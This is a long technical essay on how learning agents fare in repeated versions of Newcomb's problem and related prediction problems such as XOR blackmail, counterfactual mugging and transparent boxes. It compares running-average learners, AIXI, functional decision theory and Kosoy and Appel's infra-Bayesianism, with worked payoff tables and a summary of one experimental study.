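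A learner can discover such effects only if it credits each choice with later rewards as well as the immediate one. Against the predictor that copies the previous move, an agent that tosses a coin each round earns $1,000 more on average in rounds when it takes both boxes. But if it compares the discounted sum of rewards from each choice onwards, with γ = 0.9, the average is $899,000 higher after taking one box. If the predictor instead copies the move from 65 rounds earlier, that advantage falls to about $61, while the contents of the opaque boxes in other rounds move the sum up and down by more than $1 million. The learner would need billions of rounds to detect the advantage reliably.

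### A known last round

If the agent knows when the game will end, its choices in the last k rounds can no longer affect any box, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes in those rounds. With the mechanical predictor above, it still takes one box in every earlier round. In a game of 100 undiscounted rounds with k = 1 and a full box at the start, the agent takes one box 99 times and then both boxes in the last round, earning $100,001,000.

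The motive disappears if the predictor reasons ahead. Such a predictor works out that the agent will take both boxes in round 100, so it leaves the opaque box empty in that round whatever happened in round 99. The choice in round 99 then has no later effect, so the agent takes both boxes there too. The predictor foresees this as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agent leaves with $100,000. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, pointed out that an agent can lose the gains from many rounds in this way if the last encounter is predictable.

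An uncertain ending can preserve the motive to one-box. If the game always continues with probability 0.9, a reward k rounds away must be multiplied by 0.9ᵏ even without discounting, so one-boxing is again worthwhile for lags of up to 65 rounds. However, if the chance of another round eventually falls below 0.001 and stays there, the unravelling can start at that point. Jiborn and Rabinowicz (2003), in *Reconsidering the Foole's Rejoinder*, examine backward induction in indefinitely repeated dilemmas.

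### When the box matches the present choice

When the predictor predicts the agent's current act and ignores its past choices, taking one box today has no effect on what is in tomorrow's box, so the agent cannot be taking one box to build a reputation. The running-average learner also counts only the current round's reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero, and it still settles on one box. Demski, who defended a version of the objection against Kosoy, agreed that a learner will take one box against a perfect predictor however steeply it discounts future rewards.

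Having a last round doesn't change AIXI's choice either. In that round, AIXI maximises only that round's reward. After the 30 rounds of the earlier example, it expects $987,446 from one box and $13,554 from both, so it still takes one box. Backward induction therefore gives it no reason to take both boxes in earlier rounds.

Announcing a last round would therefore show which of the two motives an agent has. An agent that took one box so that later boxes would be filled would switch to taking both in that round, while an agent that had learned that the contents match its present choice would still take one.

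Until the second agent has learned this, a longer game gives it more reason to try one box, but only as an experiment.

So the game-theoretic explanation works if the predictor relies on the agent's past choices, but not if it predicts the current choice directly. A causal theorist can still object that the learner has mistaken a correlation for an effect, but that is a separate objection, which would apply equally if the learner used its learned model in a single game.

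### Where the agent learned to trust the predictor

Kosoy studies repetition because an agent in Newcomb's problem bases its choice on an assumption about how the predictor behaves, and it must have got that assumption from somewhere. Realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and learning normally takes a sequence of experiences. The single game leaves out those experiences but relies on what the agent would have learned from them.

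Kosoy suggested that the agent might meet many different predictors, one after another, rather than the same one repeatedly. Suppose it has met 50, varied its choices, and found that 49 predicted correctly, with no sign that they were more accurate for one choice than the other. It now plays a single game with a new predictor and expects no more games. A simple estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, puts the new predictor's accuracy at 50/52, or about 96%. The expected payoffs are then $961,538 for taking one box and $39,462 for taking both. According to Kosoy, the agent will have learned a model in which one-boxing causes the predictor to cooperate, so it takes one box although there is no later round to influence.

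This works only if the agent has sometimes departed from its habits. If it had always taken one box, 50 full boxes could just mean that the predictors knew its reputation. The agent also has to assume that the new predictor resembles the old ones, which its experience supports but cannot guarantee.

### A predictor much weaker than the agent

Demski raised a harder problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has so much more computing power than the predictor that it can work out the forecast before it chooses. It then knows what the opaque box holds, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case. But this argument is short enough for even a weak predictor to follow, so the predictor expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher's statement of the problem and calls it a case in which more computing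 power appears to hurt.

The post compares two formal versions, one by Vladimir Slepnev, in which the agent and the predictor look for mathematical proofs about each other. They use two systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic and ZFC set theory, which is stronger and can prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. The agent looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then smaller amounts, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

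In the version where the agent gets the million, it uses ZFC but considers only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent takes one box because it can prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box.

In the other version, the agent and the predictor swap systems. The agent now has time to trace everything the predictor does, but its weaker axioms cannot show that the predictor's proofs are reliable. It proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty, and takes both either way. The predictor can prove that the agent will do this, so the box is empty. A commenter on the post points out that the agent does not know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to two-box. The agent's computing power is then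 only part of the problem, because the agent also has no grounds for trusting the predictor.

A learner might get those grounds from experience. Kosoy replied to Demski that the outcome depends on how the weak predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, it is simple enough for the agent to have a correct hypothesis about it. The agent then discovers that taking one box for long enough leads the predictor to fill the box, and converges to one-boxing. If the predictor only analyses source code, the agent still ends up taking both boxes.

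She also doubted that an agent should have to do well in the purely logical version. She joked about a one-line "predictor" that always defects, with a code comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. The other player's choice could not change what this program does. Demski accepted that some predictors must be too weak for the agent to care about, and was willing to drop the purely logical cases as a test.

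### Does the two-boxer merely prefer the present?

Demski then considered a version in which the encounters are rare. If the agent discounts steeply enough between them, the immediate $1,000 outweighs the later million, and the agent takes both boxes even though the weak predictor learns from its choices. He thought such an agent might still regret not being the sort that predictably takes one box.

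Kosoy answered that this agent should take both boxes, since it prefers to sacrifice the future for short-term gain. Suppose that the discount factor from one encounter to the next is 0.0005 and that the predictor always predicts the agent's previous choice. Leaving out the contents of the first opaque box, which the agent cannot affect, always taking both boxes has a discounted value of $1,000.50 at the start, and always taking one has a value of $500.25. A policy that sometimes takes one box also does worse than always taking both, so two-boxing is best by the agent's own standard.

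Demski compared this to hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent's preference between two future rewards can reverse as they come closer. But an agent with a constant discount factor has no such reversal as long as the predictor sees only past choices. At the first encounter, it doesn't want to bind itself secretly to take one box at the second, because it would lose $1,000 at the second encounter to gain $1 million at the third, and it already rejects the same trade between the first and second.

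The agent's preference does change if the predictor can see a commitment before filling the box. At the first encounter, getting the second box filled by promising to take only that box is worth 0.0005 × $999,000, or $499.50. Kosoy agreed that the agent would take both boxes this time and then make the promise if it could. Once the second box is full, the agent would rather break the promise. Its preference reverses because the box has been filled, and this would happen at any discount factor above zero, which supports Demski's suspicion that something other than discounting is going on.

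He tried to show this by changing the case again, so that the agent and the predictor read each other's source code and think for a while before the first round. The predictor is then probably right from the start. A one-boxing agent earns more in the first round itself, so a preference for the present can't explain why the two-boxer earns less.

Kosoy objected that a much more powerful agent could compute the forecast and do the opposite, so the predictor could not be reliably right. Kosoy also argued that the agent would still have to learn somewhere that first-round predictions are accurate, for instance from a series of other predictors. Demski replied that the agent could do the opposite but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. He agreed that two-boxing makes sense for an agent that steeply discounts future rewards if the first forecast is random or fixed.

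If the forecast depends only on earlier choices, Kosoy is right that the steep discounter gets what it prefers. If it depends on how the agent reasons in the current round, the two-boxer loses money in that same round, which is worse by its own standard, and Demski has good grounds for calling that a mistake. Kosoy mostly sets steep discounters aside and studies what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, because an agent that starts out ignorant and cares only about the near future has no time to learn.

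### Practice in thought

An agent that plays only one game would still have to discover that it benefits from being predictable. Demski proposed that it spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller, randomly drawn problems of the same kind. Although it tries only to maximise its score on the current problem, it can learn to make some decisions early, before it starts calculations that a weaker predictor cannot follow. He conceded that if it learns this too late, it probably can't do better than taking both boxes.

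Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and described a repeated version. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and simulates the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much compute for the predictor. The agent can then learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and avoids such programs, so limiting its own computation becomes part of the action that earns the money.

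Demski had set out the general idea a year earlier, in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). A chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the game mentally, loses, and decides against the move. The imagined game serves as an earlier round. An agent can likewise learn from versions of its current problem that are small enough to examine, including the same game with less time to think. Two agents that do this could play tit-for-tat in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each responding to what the other does in the simpler versions. A weak predictor can also learn this way, because once powerful agents settle into a reliable pattern, it can forecast their behavior without repeating their calculations.

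If this is right, Schmidt-Petri's distinction between single and repeated games is less sharp, because players can reason about a single game as if it had earlier rounds. But Demski offers the idea as an informal aid to intuition, and notes that repetition also allows bad outcomes. According to the folk theorem of game theory, repeated play can sustain almost any result, including one in which both players nearly always defect.

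*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) gives an example in which practicing in thought teaches an agent the wrong habit. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do, and improves those probabilities as it learns. The agent takes either 5 or 10 points. It also receives up to 100 points if the predictor expects it to take the 5, so taking the 5 corresponds to one-boxing. The predictor uses the same probabilities as the agent and knows no more than the agent does.

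The agent learns about its less usual choice from the occasions when simpler versions of itself explored at random. Neither the agent nor the predictor can foresee those occasions, so taking the 5 on one of them doesn't change the prediction and earns 5 points less than taking the 10 would have. The agent learns to take the 10 almost every time and gets about 10 points, whereas an agent that predictably took the 5 would get about 105. Garrabrant notes that a much more powerful predictor could foresee the exploration, and then trying the 5 would bring the larger reward. So learning from simpler versions of itself, like learning from repeated play in the world, can teach the agent to take the 5 only if the predictor foresees the exploration.

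## Which other prediction problems can a learner master?

A running-average learner repeats acts that have been followed by high rewards, so it takes one box when the predictor foresees its acts. In other problems with equally good predictors, the same habit loses money. Decision theorists invented these problems to be played once, but a learner can play each repeatedly.

### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer's letter claims that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only when this claim is true. (XOR is the logician's "exclusive or".)

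An owner who always pays gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99% of the time. An owner who always refuses gets it only when there are termites. The chance of termites is 1% for both, so their average losses per round are:

Always pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

Always refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Suppose a running-average learner starts with both estimates at zero and pays when it receives the first letter. It finds no termites, so its estimate for paying falls to −$1,000. Refusing now looks better, so it refuses when the next letter comes. This time it finds termites, and its estimate for refusing falls to −$1,000,000. From then on it pays. Every later letter confirms the two estimates exactly, and the learner loses $990 a round more than it would by refusing.

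EDT also recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. CDT recommends refusing, because paying cannot affect whether there are termites. In the discussion below his post, Finnveden wrote that he expects learners without a world model to learn EDT's policy in most or all situations, and they do learn it in this problem.

Someone who pays receives letters in 99% of rounds instead of 1%. This is the main disadvantage of being someone who pays, but the learner's averages omit it because they cover only what follows the act, and the letter comes before the act. AIXI has the same difficulty because, under the chronological condition, a letter in its programs cannot depend on the payment that comes after it.

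A learner that compared whole policies could discover that refusing is better, but it would have to follow each policy for about 80,000 rounds before the difference in average loss was twice its typical error. Termite damage makes the loss per round vary by about $100,000, and the two policies differ by only $990.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The average payoffs are:

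Pay when asked: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

Refuse when asked: $0

The running-average learner loses $100 when it pays and nothing when it refuses, so it learns to refuse. It makes no choice after tails, so the $10,000 never enters the average for either action. CDT and EDT also recommend refusing once the coin has landed heads.

After tails, nobody asks the agent to pay, so it never sees whether the prediction about it was right. An agent that compared a series of rounds in which it paid with a series in which it refused would notice that it received the $10,000 only during the first. But a predictor that based its predictions on the agent's past choices would explain this equally well. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn from experience that a payment depends on what it would have done in a situation that did not occur.

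She suggested letting the agent commit itself before the toss. Committing is then an ordinary act that earns $4,950 on average, so a running-average learner would learn to do it. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew much and suffer for them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time. She also wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve this problem.

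### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before it chooses. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full. An agent that would take only the full box gets $1,000,000, and an agent that would take both finds the second box empty and gets $1,000.

A running-average learner's behavior here depends on whether the predictor ever makes mistakes. If the predictor is perfect and foresees even exploratory choices, the box is full only in rounds when the learner takes one box. The learner never observes that taking both from a full box pays $1,001,000, so its estimate for that act stays at its initial value of zero and it settles on one box. It earns the million only because that initial estimate was low. If the estimate had started above $1,000,000, the learner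 would have planned to take both, and the box would have been empty whenever the learner wasn't exploring.

Now suppose that the predictor fills the box by mistake in 1% of the rounds in which it expects the agent to take both. If the learner explores in 10% of rounds, then about once in 1,000 rounds it finds a full box and takes both. One such round raises its estimate for taking both to $1,001,000, and its estimate for taking one stays at $1,000,000. It therefore takes both from then on, and apart from exploration it averages:

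0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The learner's estimates are correct when it already knows that the box is full, but they don't account for how its choice in that situation affects the chance of seeing a full box.

### Functional decision theory as the standard

To say that a learner has done badly in these problems, we need a standard. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells the agent to choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An agent that follows it compares whole policies, giving each policy the payoff it has when the predictor expects that very policy. The table uses perfect predictors except in the last row:

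| Problem | Running-average learner | Its average per round | Policy FDT recommends | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | $1,000,000 | Take one box | $1,000,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Pays | −$10,990 | Refuse | −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | $0 | Pay | $4,950 |
| Transparent boxes, 1% filled by mistake | Takes both from a full box | $11,000 | Take one from a full box | $1,000,000 |

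The case for FDT's policies is that they earn the most on average over many rounds. A causal decision theorist need not accept this standard, because paying $100 after the coin has landed heads brings the agent nothing.

Finnveden was confident in 2019 that FDT gives the right answers in simple problems of this kind, but he pointed out that nobody had turned it into a complete formal theory. FDT requires the agent to work out what would be true if its decision procedure, a fixed piece of mathematics, had a different output. It is also no help to an agent that doesn't yet know how the predictor behaves.

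### Why ordinary hypotheses fail

The guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, the agent can become certain of something false. Suppose the world consists of two bits and the agent considers 00, 01 and 10 possible, but not 11. If the world is 11 and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0.

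Such gaps are hard to avoid in problems with predictors. An agent's hypotheses, like AIXI's, must be simpler to compute than the agent itself, but a world that contains a predictor of the agent is not simpler. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world is easy to compute, since they assign probability 1 to that belief.

In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, this does little harm, because the short rule "full if the agent takes one box" fits everything the agent sees. XOR blackmail has no such rule, because the letter depends on a later act, and a hypothesis could predict the letter only by computing the agent's choice.

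### Hypotheses that leave facts open

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with worlds that are too complicated to be among an agent's hypotheses. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presents it as a solution to this problem that also leads to an implementation of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. (The authors no longer recommend that sequence to beginners, because its notation is out of date.)

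An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it can leave some facts completely open. For a single yes-or-no event, the set might contain every distribution that gives the event a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. For an endless sequence of bits, it might contain every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are all 0, so the odd-numbered bits could follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce.

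The agent has prior weights for its hypotheses, as a Bayesian does. Within each hypothesis, however, it plans for the worst case. If hypothesis Hᵢ has weight wᵢ, the value of a policy π is:

V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · min(e in Hᵢ) E[U | π, e]

Here e is one of the environments that Hᵢ allows, and U is the agent's total reward. The agent picks the policy with the highest V. Each hypothesis rules out many conceivable worlds, so the agent does not prepare for the worst of them all. A hypothesis under which every policy does equally badly does not affect the choice.

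Kosoy had already applied an early form of this idea to XOR blackmail in the discussion of Finnveden's post. She considered two hypotheses:

- Termites come in 1% of rounds whatever the agent does. When the letters come is left open.
- If the agent pays after a letter, there are no termites. Everything else is left open.

Under the first hypothesis, an agent that refuses loses $10,000 a round on average, however the letters arrive. The second hypothesis also fits everything the agent observes, but it allows a worst case in which no letter ever comes and there are termites in every round, so the agent loses $1,000,000 each time. The agent can do better by relying on the first hypothesis, so it learns to refuse.

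For this to work, the first hypothesis must be about the rate of termites over all rounds, without specifying how strongly letters and termites are correlated. An agent that refuses finds termites after every letter, so its experience would soon refute a hypothesis that put the rate at 1% after each letter.

### Turning predictions into states

A more general method works for many prediction problems. It builds a hypothesis from the rules of the problem as follows:

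1. At the start of each round, the world is in a state that includes a predicted policy. The hypothesis leaves open which policy that is.
2. What the agent sees and receives follows from the problem's rules for that predicted policy.
3. If the agent's act contradicts the predicted policy, the state becomes impossible and its probability drops to zero.
4. The next round begins with a new predicted policy, again left open.

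In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the payoffs under this hypothesis are:

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Impossible | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Impossible | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box because it ignores impossible cases when it looks for the worst one. If wrong predictions were possible, the worst case would be $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the agent would take both.

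In the interview with AXRP, Kosoy said the theory originally gave the agent infinite reward whenever a prediction turned out false. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent behaved as if the predictions would come true. She called this ad hoc, and the later version replaces the infinite reward with an impossible event. An agent facing a perfect predictor never sees a false prediction, so its experience cannot refute either version.

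In problems where chance plays a part, an act may contradict the prediction in only some of the possible cases. The theory then counts losses instead of rewards, so that the probability that disappears adds no loss. For XOR blackmail, the average losses are:

| | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

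An agent might pay although the state specifies that it will refuse. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, so it loses nothing. With probability 0.01 a letter comes, the agent pays, and this case becomes impossible. The total is $0, which is not the worst case.

If the state specifies that the agent will pay but the agent refuses, it gets a letter with probability 0.99, and its refusal makes these cases impossible. In the remaining 1% there are termites and no letter, which adds an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Refusing therefore has the smaller worst-case loss, and FDT also recommends it.

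### Remembering what did not happen

Counterfactual mugging raises a further difficulty because the agent has to pay after learning that the coin landed heads. If it dropped the tails cases from its calculation, it would refuse.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording the cases that did not occur. Each distribution in a hypothesis has a weight λ, which is how probable the observed branch was in advance, and a constant b, which is the expected loss from the other branches.

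To see how this works, measure losses as the amount by which the agent falls short of $10,000. Paying after heads falls short by $10,100 and refusing by $10,000. After heads, λ is 0.5. If the predictor expected the agent to pay, b is $0, because tails would have brought the full $10,000. If it expected a refusal, b is 0.5 × $10,000, or $5,000. The losses are then:

| After heads | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
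|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 10,100 + 0 = $5,050 | 0 + 5,000 = $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0 = $0 | 0.5 × 10,000 + 5,000 = $10,000 | $10,000 |

The agent pays. Its worst-case losses after seeing the coin are the same as those it would have calculated before the toss, so it has no reason to change its plan. A worst-case loss of $5,050 corresponds to an average payoff of $4,950.

In 2019, Kosoy thought such learners could not master counterfactual mugging unless they could commit themselves in advance. By the time of the AXRP interview, she counted it among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves, because the theory could now express the predictor's behaviour as a hypothesis. The agent still needs this hypothesis in its prior.

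### Pseudocausality

The method fails for transparent boxes if the predictor is perfect. Consider only policies that take both boxes when the second one is empty, since the predictor cares only about what the agent would do with a full box:

| | Predicted to take one from a full box | Predicted to take both from a full box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take one from a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
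| Would take both from a full box | Impossible | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The problem arises in the top row, where the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the box empty. The agent then takes both, as predicted, and never shows what it would have done if the box had been full. Nothing contradicts the prediction, so this case remains possible. Both policies have the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that earns the million.

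The pseudocausality condition excludes such problems. A problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories all agree with π* is also optimal. In other words, a policy can't do worse than π* merely because of what it would do in situations that never arise when the agent follows that policy.

With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, the optimal policy π* takes only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. An agent that always takes both only ever sees the second box empty, so it always acts as π* would. Yet it earns $1,000 and π* earns $1,000,000, so the problem violates pseudocausality. XOR blackmail satisfies pseudocausality, because an agent whose policy is to pay sometimes receives a letter and then pays, which π* would not do.

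Pseudocausality can hold even when the boxes are transparent. It holds, for example, if the perfect predictor leaves the second box empty only when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only the second box if it is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. As Kosoy told AXRP, the predictor cannot show an agent with this policy an empty box, because the agent would take only that box and prove the prediction wrong.

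A theorem shows that if pseudocausality holds, the smallest worst-case loss under the constructed hypothesis approaches the smallest loss possible in the original problem as the discount factor approaches 1. Policies that are optimal for the hypothesis in this limit are also optimal for the original problem.

A little noise restores the condition. Suppose again that the predictor mistakenly fills the box in 1% of the rounds in which it expects the agent to take both. An agent that always takes both boxes will then sometimes do so after seeing that the box is full, which π* would not do.

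The noise helps only over many rounds. If the predictor wrongly expects an agent to take both from a full box, the agent has a 1% chance in each round of proving it wrong. That 1% of the probability disappears, and the rest carries over to the next round. After 100 such rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left. The table shows the resulting worst-case loss per round, measured as the shortfall from $1,001,000:

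| Number of rounds | Would take one from a full box | Would take both from a full box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 10 | $904,000 | $990,000 |
| 100 | $366,000 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 | $37,000 | $990,000 |

In the worst case for 1,000 rounds, the predictor is wrong about the first agent in only about 100 of them, because more mistakes would eliminate too much of the probability. As the number of rounds grows, this agent's loss approaches $1,000, the amount the best policy gives up by leaving the small box.

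Noise therefore gives the infra-Bayesian agent a reason to take one box, whereas the running-average learner learns from it that taking both boxes pays more when the opaque box is full.

### From planning to learning

The theorem assumes that the agent plans with the right hypothesis, so it doesn't show whether the agent can find that hypothesis among others. Kosoy and Appel call a collection of hypotheses learnable if some family of policies does almost as well on each of them as an agent that knew from the start which one was true, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1. They proved that if a collection is learnable, an agent that gives every hypothesis in it some weight and plans optimally will learn it.

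Not every collection is learnable, because an early mistake may do permanent damage. That can't happen in the repeated problems above, because each round starts afresh. Kosoy notes that a standard algorithm called Exp3, which chooses among options whose payoffs an adversary may set, would be enough for these problems if the agent treated each policy as an option. But she regards this as blind trial and error. With two acts and ten situations, the agent has 1,024 policies to try, and with thirty situations it has more than a billion.

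She wants an algorithm that uses regularities in the world to learn faster. She describes infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a desideratum, meaning a specification of what an agent should achieve, rather than an algorithm. Algorithms with good guarantees exist for some simpler classes of hypotheses. She wrote that nobody had yet proposed one for the class that includes counterfactual mugging, although she thought it very likely that one exists.

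### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores a finite list of weighted distributions, each with its constant, calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a grid, and samples its action from the policy with the highest worst-case value. It handles only problems in which every round is the same and the agent observes nothing before it acts.

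They first checked the program against an ordinary Bayesian learner on four bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that each pay 1 with some fixed probability. When each of the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses specified exact probabilities, the two learners behaved identically.

In the second test, the chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and it could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 a round. That is at most 0.3 worse than the better arm, when the chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always chose arm 1 could do 0.5 worse. The classical agents were certain of one particular pair of probabilities, and some chose arm 1. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen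 arm 2, and that no agent learned anything in this test.

In the third test, the Newcomb problem, the agent again had nothing to learn. The researchers report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, two problems in which Bell and colleagues had studied ratifiable policies.

The agent did have to learn in the last test, the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether the world was safe or risky, and the Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability. The table shows the results for agents that always took the act that looked best:

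| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior. With it, the agent's catastrophe rate was 64.5% and its median regret was 595.2.

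When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Its caution hurt its performance when most worlds were safe. The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which choosing the worse arm of a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round. A median regret of 39.6 would then mean that the agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It learned which arm gave the higher reward but avoided that arm in case it was a trap.

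The trap bandit tests bad priors more than missing hypotheses, because the Bayesian agents did consider the risky world possible. It also has no predictor, and the paper's other experiment, which does have one, gives the agent nothing to learn. The paper does not test XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging or transparent boxes, in which the agent observes something before it acts. The researchers list small hypothesis spaces and finite outcomes among the limits of their program, and note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

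### Does the theory only return what its designers put in?

Some critics think that infra-Bayesianism makes the solution to Newcomb's problem look deeper than it is. One objected that the theory adds wrong predictions to the model, gives them infinite reward, and then excludes them because of that reward, when its designers could just as well have removed them by hand. Another reader pointed out that in Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner who is certain that the predictor makes no mistakes gets the same result.

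Defenders of the theory accept the second objection for Newcomb's problem, but reply that the two approaches differ in counterfactual mugging, where the evidential reasoner refuses to pay. Kosoy answered the first objection by saying that the newer version no longer needs the infinite reward. More importantly, she thinks the objection overlooks that an infra-Bayesian learner is supposed to learn its model from experience.

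The objection is right about a single game of Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing has the better worst case only because somebody has marked two cells of the payoff table as impossible. Kosoy's reply is convincing to the extent that an agent with a broad prior would find this hypothesis by itself. The result about learnable collections supports her in principle, but nobody has shown an agent doing this in an experiment.

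Critics also disagree with Kosoy about pseudocausality. One expected a good learner to cope with transparent boxes even when the predictor is perfect, but Kosoy leans towards not requiring this. FDT's policy specifies what the agent should do on seeing a full box, even if the agent's hypothesis implies that it will never see one. But an agent that observes something its hypothesis rules out has to discard the hypothesis, and with it the reason for following the policy. She suspects that the requirement can be proved impossible to meet, but has not given a proof.

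Such a proof would need careful assumptions, since the running-average learner can earn the million from a perfect predictor if its initial estimates happen to be low. Kosoy later noted that an agent using infra-Bayesian physicalism, a successor theory, would take one box in the repeated transparent problem. Such an agent can still do worse than FDT in other problems. Suppose that an agent presses one of two buttons and then faces Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. An infra-Bayesian physicalist agent might take both boxes, because it does not regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as something it can predict.

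## What changes when the agent also predicts its own actions?

Each hypothesis that AIXI considers takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs only percepts. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it models, can use hypotheses that generate both its actions and its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such a hypothesis a universe.

A universe for Newcomb's problem can follow the physical order of events. It first gives the agent a character, one-boxer or two-boxer, with equal probability. The predictor reads the character and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The agent then acts in character 99% of the time. Before the agent considers its act, the box is full with probability one half. When the agent considers taking one box, Bayes' rule gives:

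P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

The same calculation gives 0.01 for taking both boxes. The act is evidence about the agent's character, and therefore about everything else that character influences, even though it has no effect on the box in this universe.

An agent that also predicts its own actions avoids the obstacle that knowledge of physics created for AIXI. AIXI's programs did not generate its own choice, so it needed a separate rule for its own box. A universe generates every player's choice, including the agent's, so one rule covers all the players. Even if the money goes into the box before the agent moves, taking one box is still evidence that the money is there.

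### Updating on the next act or on the whole plan

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out how an agent with such a model could plan over several steps. Their model contains a hidden state s, which can influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent knows the model from the start but not the hidden state. To predict the next percept, it averages over the possible hidden states, using one of three sets of probabilities:

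- Sequential causal decision theory uses P(s | history).
- Action-evidential decision theory uses P(s | history, next action).
- Policy-evidential decision theory uses P(s | history, policy for all remaining steps).

Past actions count as evidence under all three rules. An intervention provides no evidence, so planning later interventions does not change the prediction for the next percept, and the causal rule needs no separate version for policies.

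For a single choice, the two evidential rules agree. They give different values when the agent may first look into the opaque box. The table assumes a predictor that is right 99% of the time and even odds, before the agent acts, that the box is full:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
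| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

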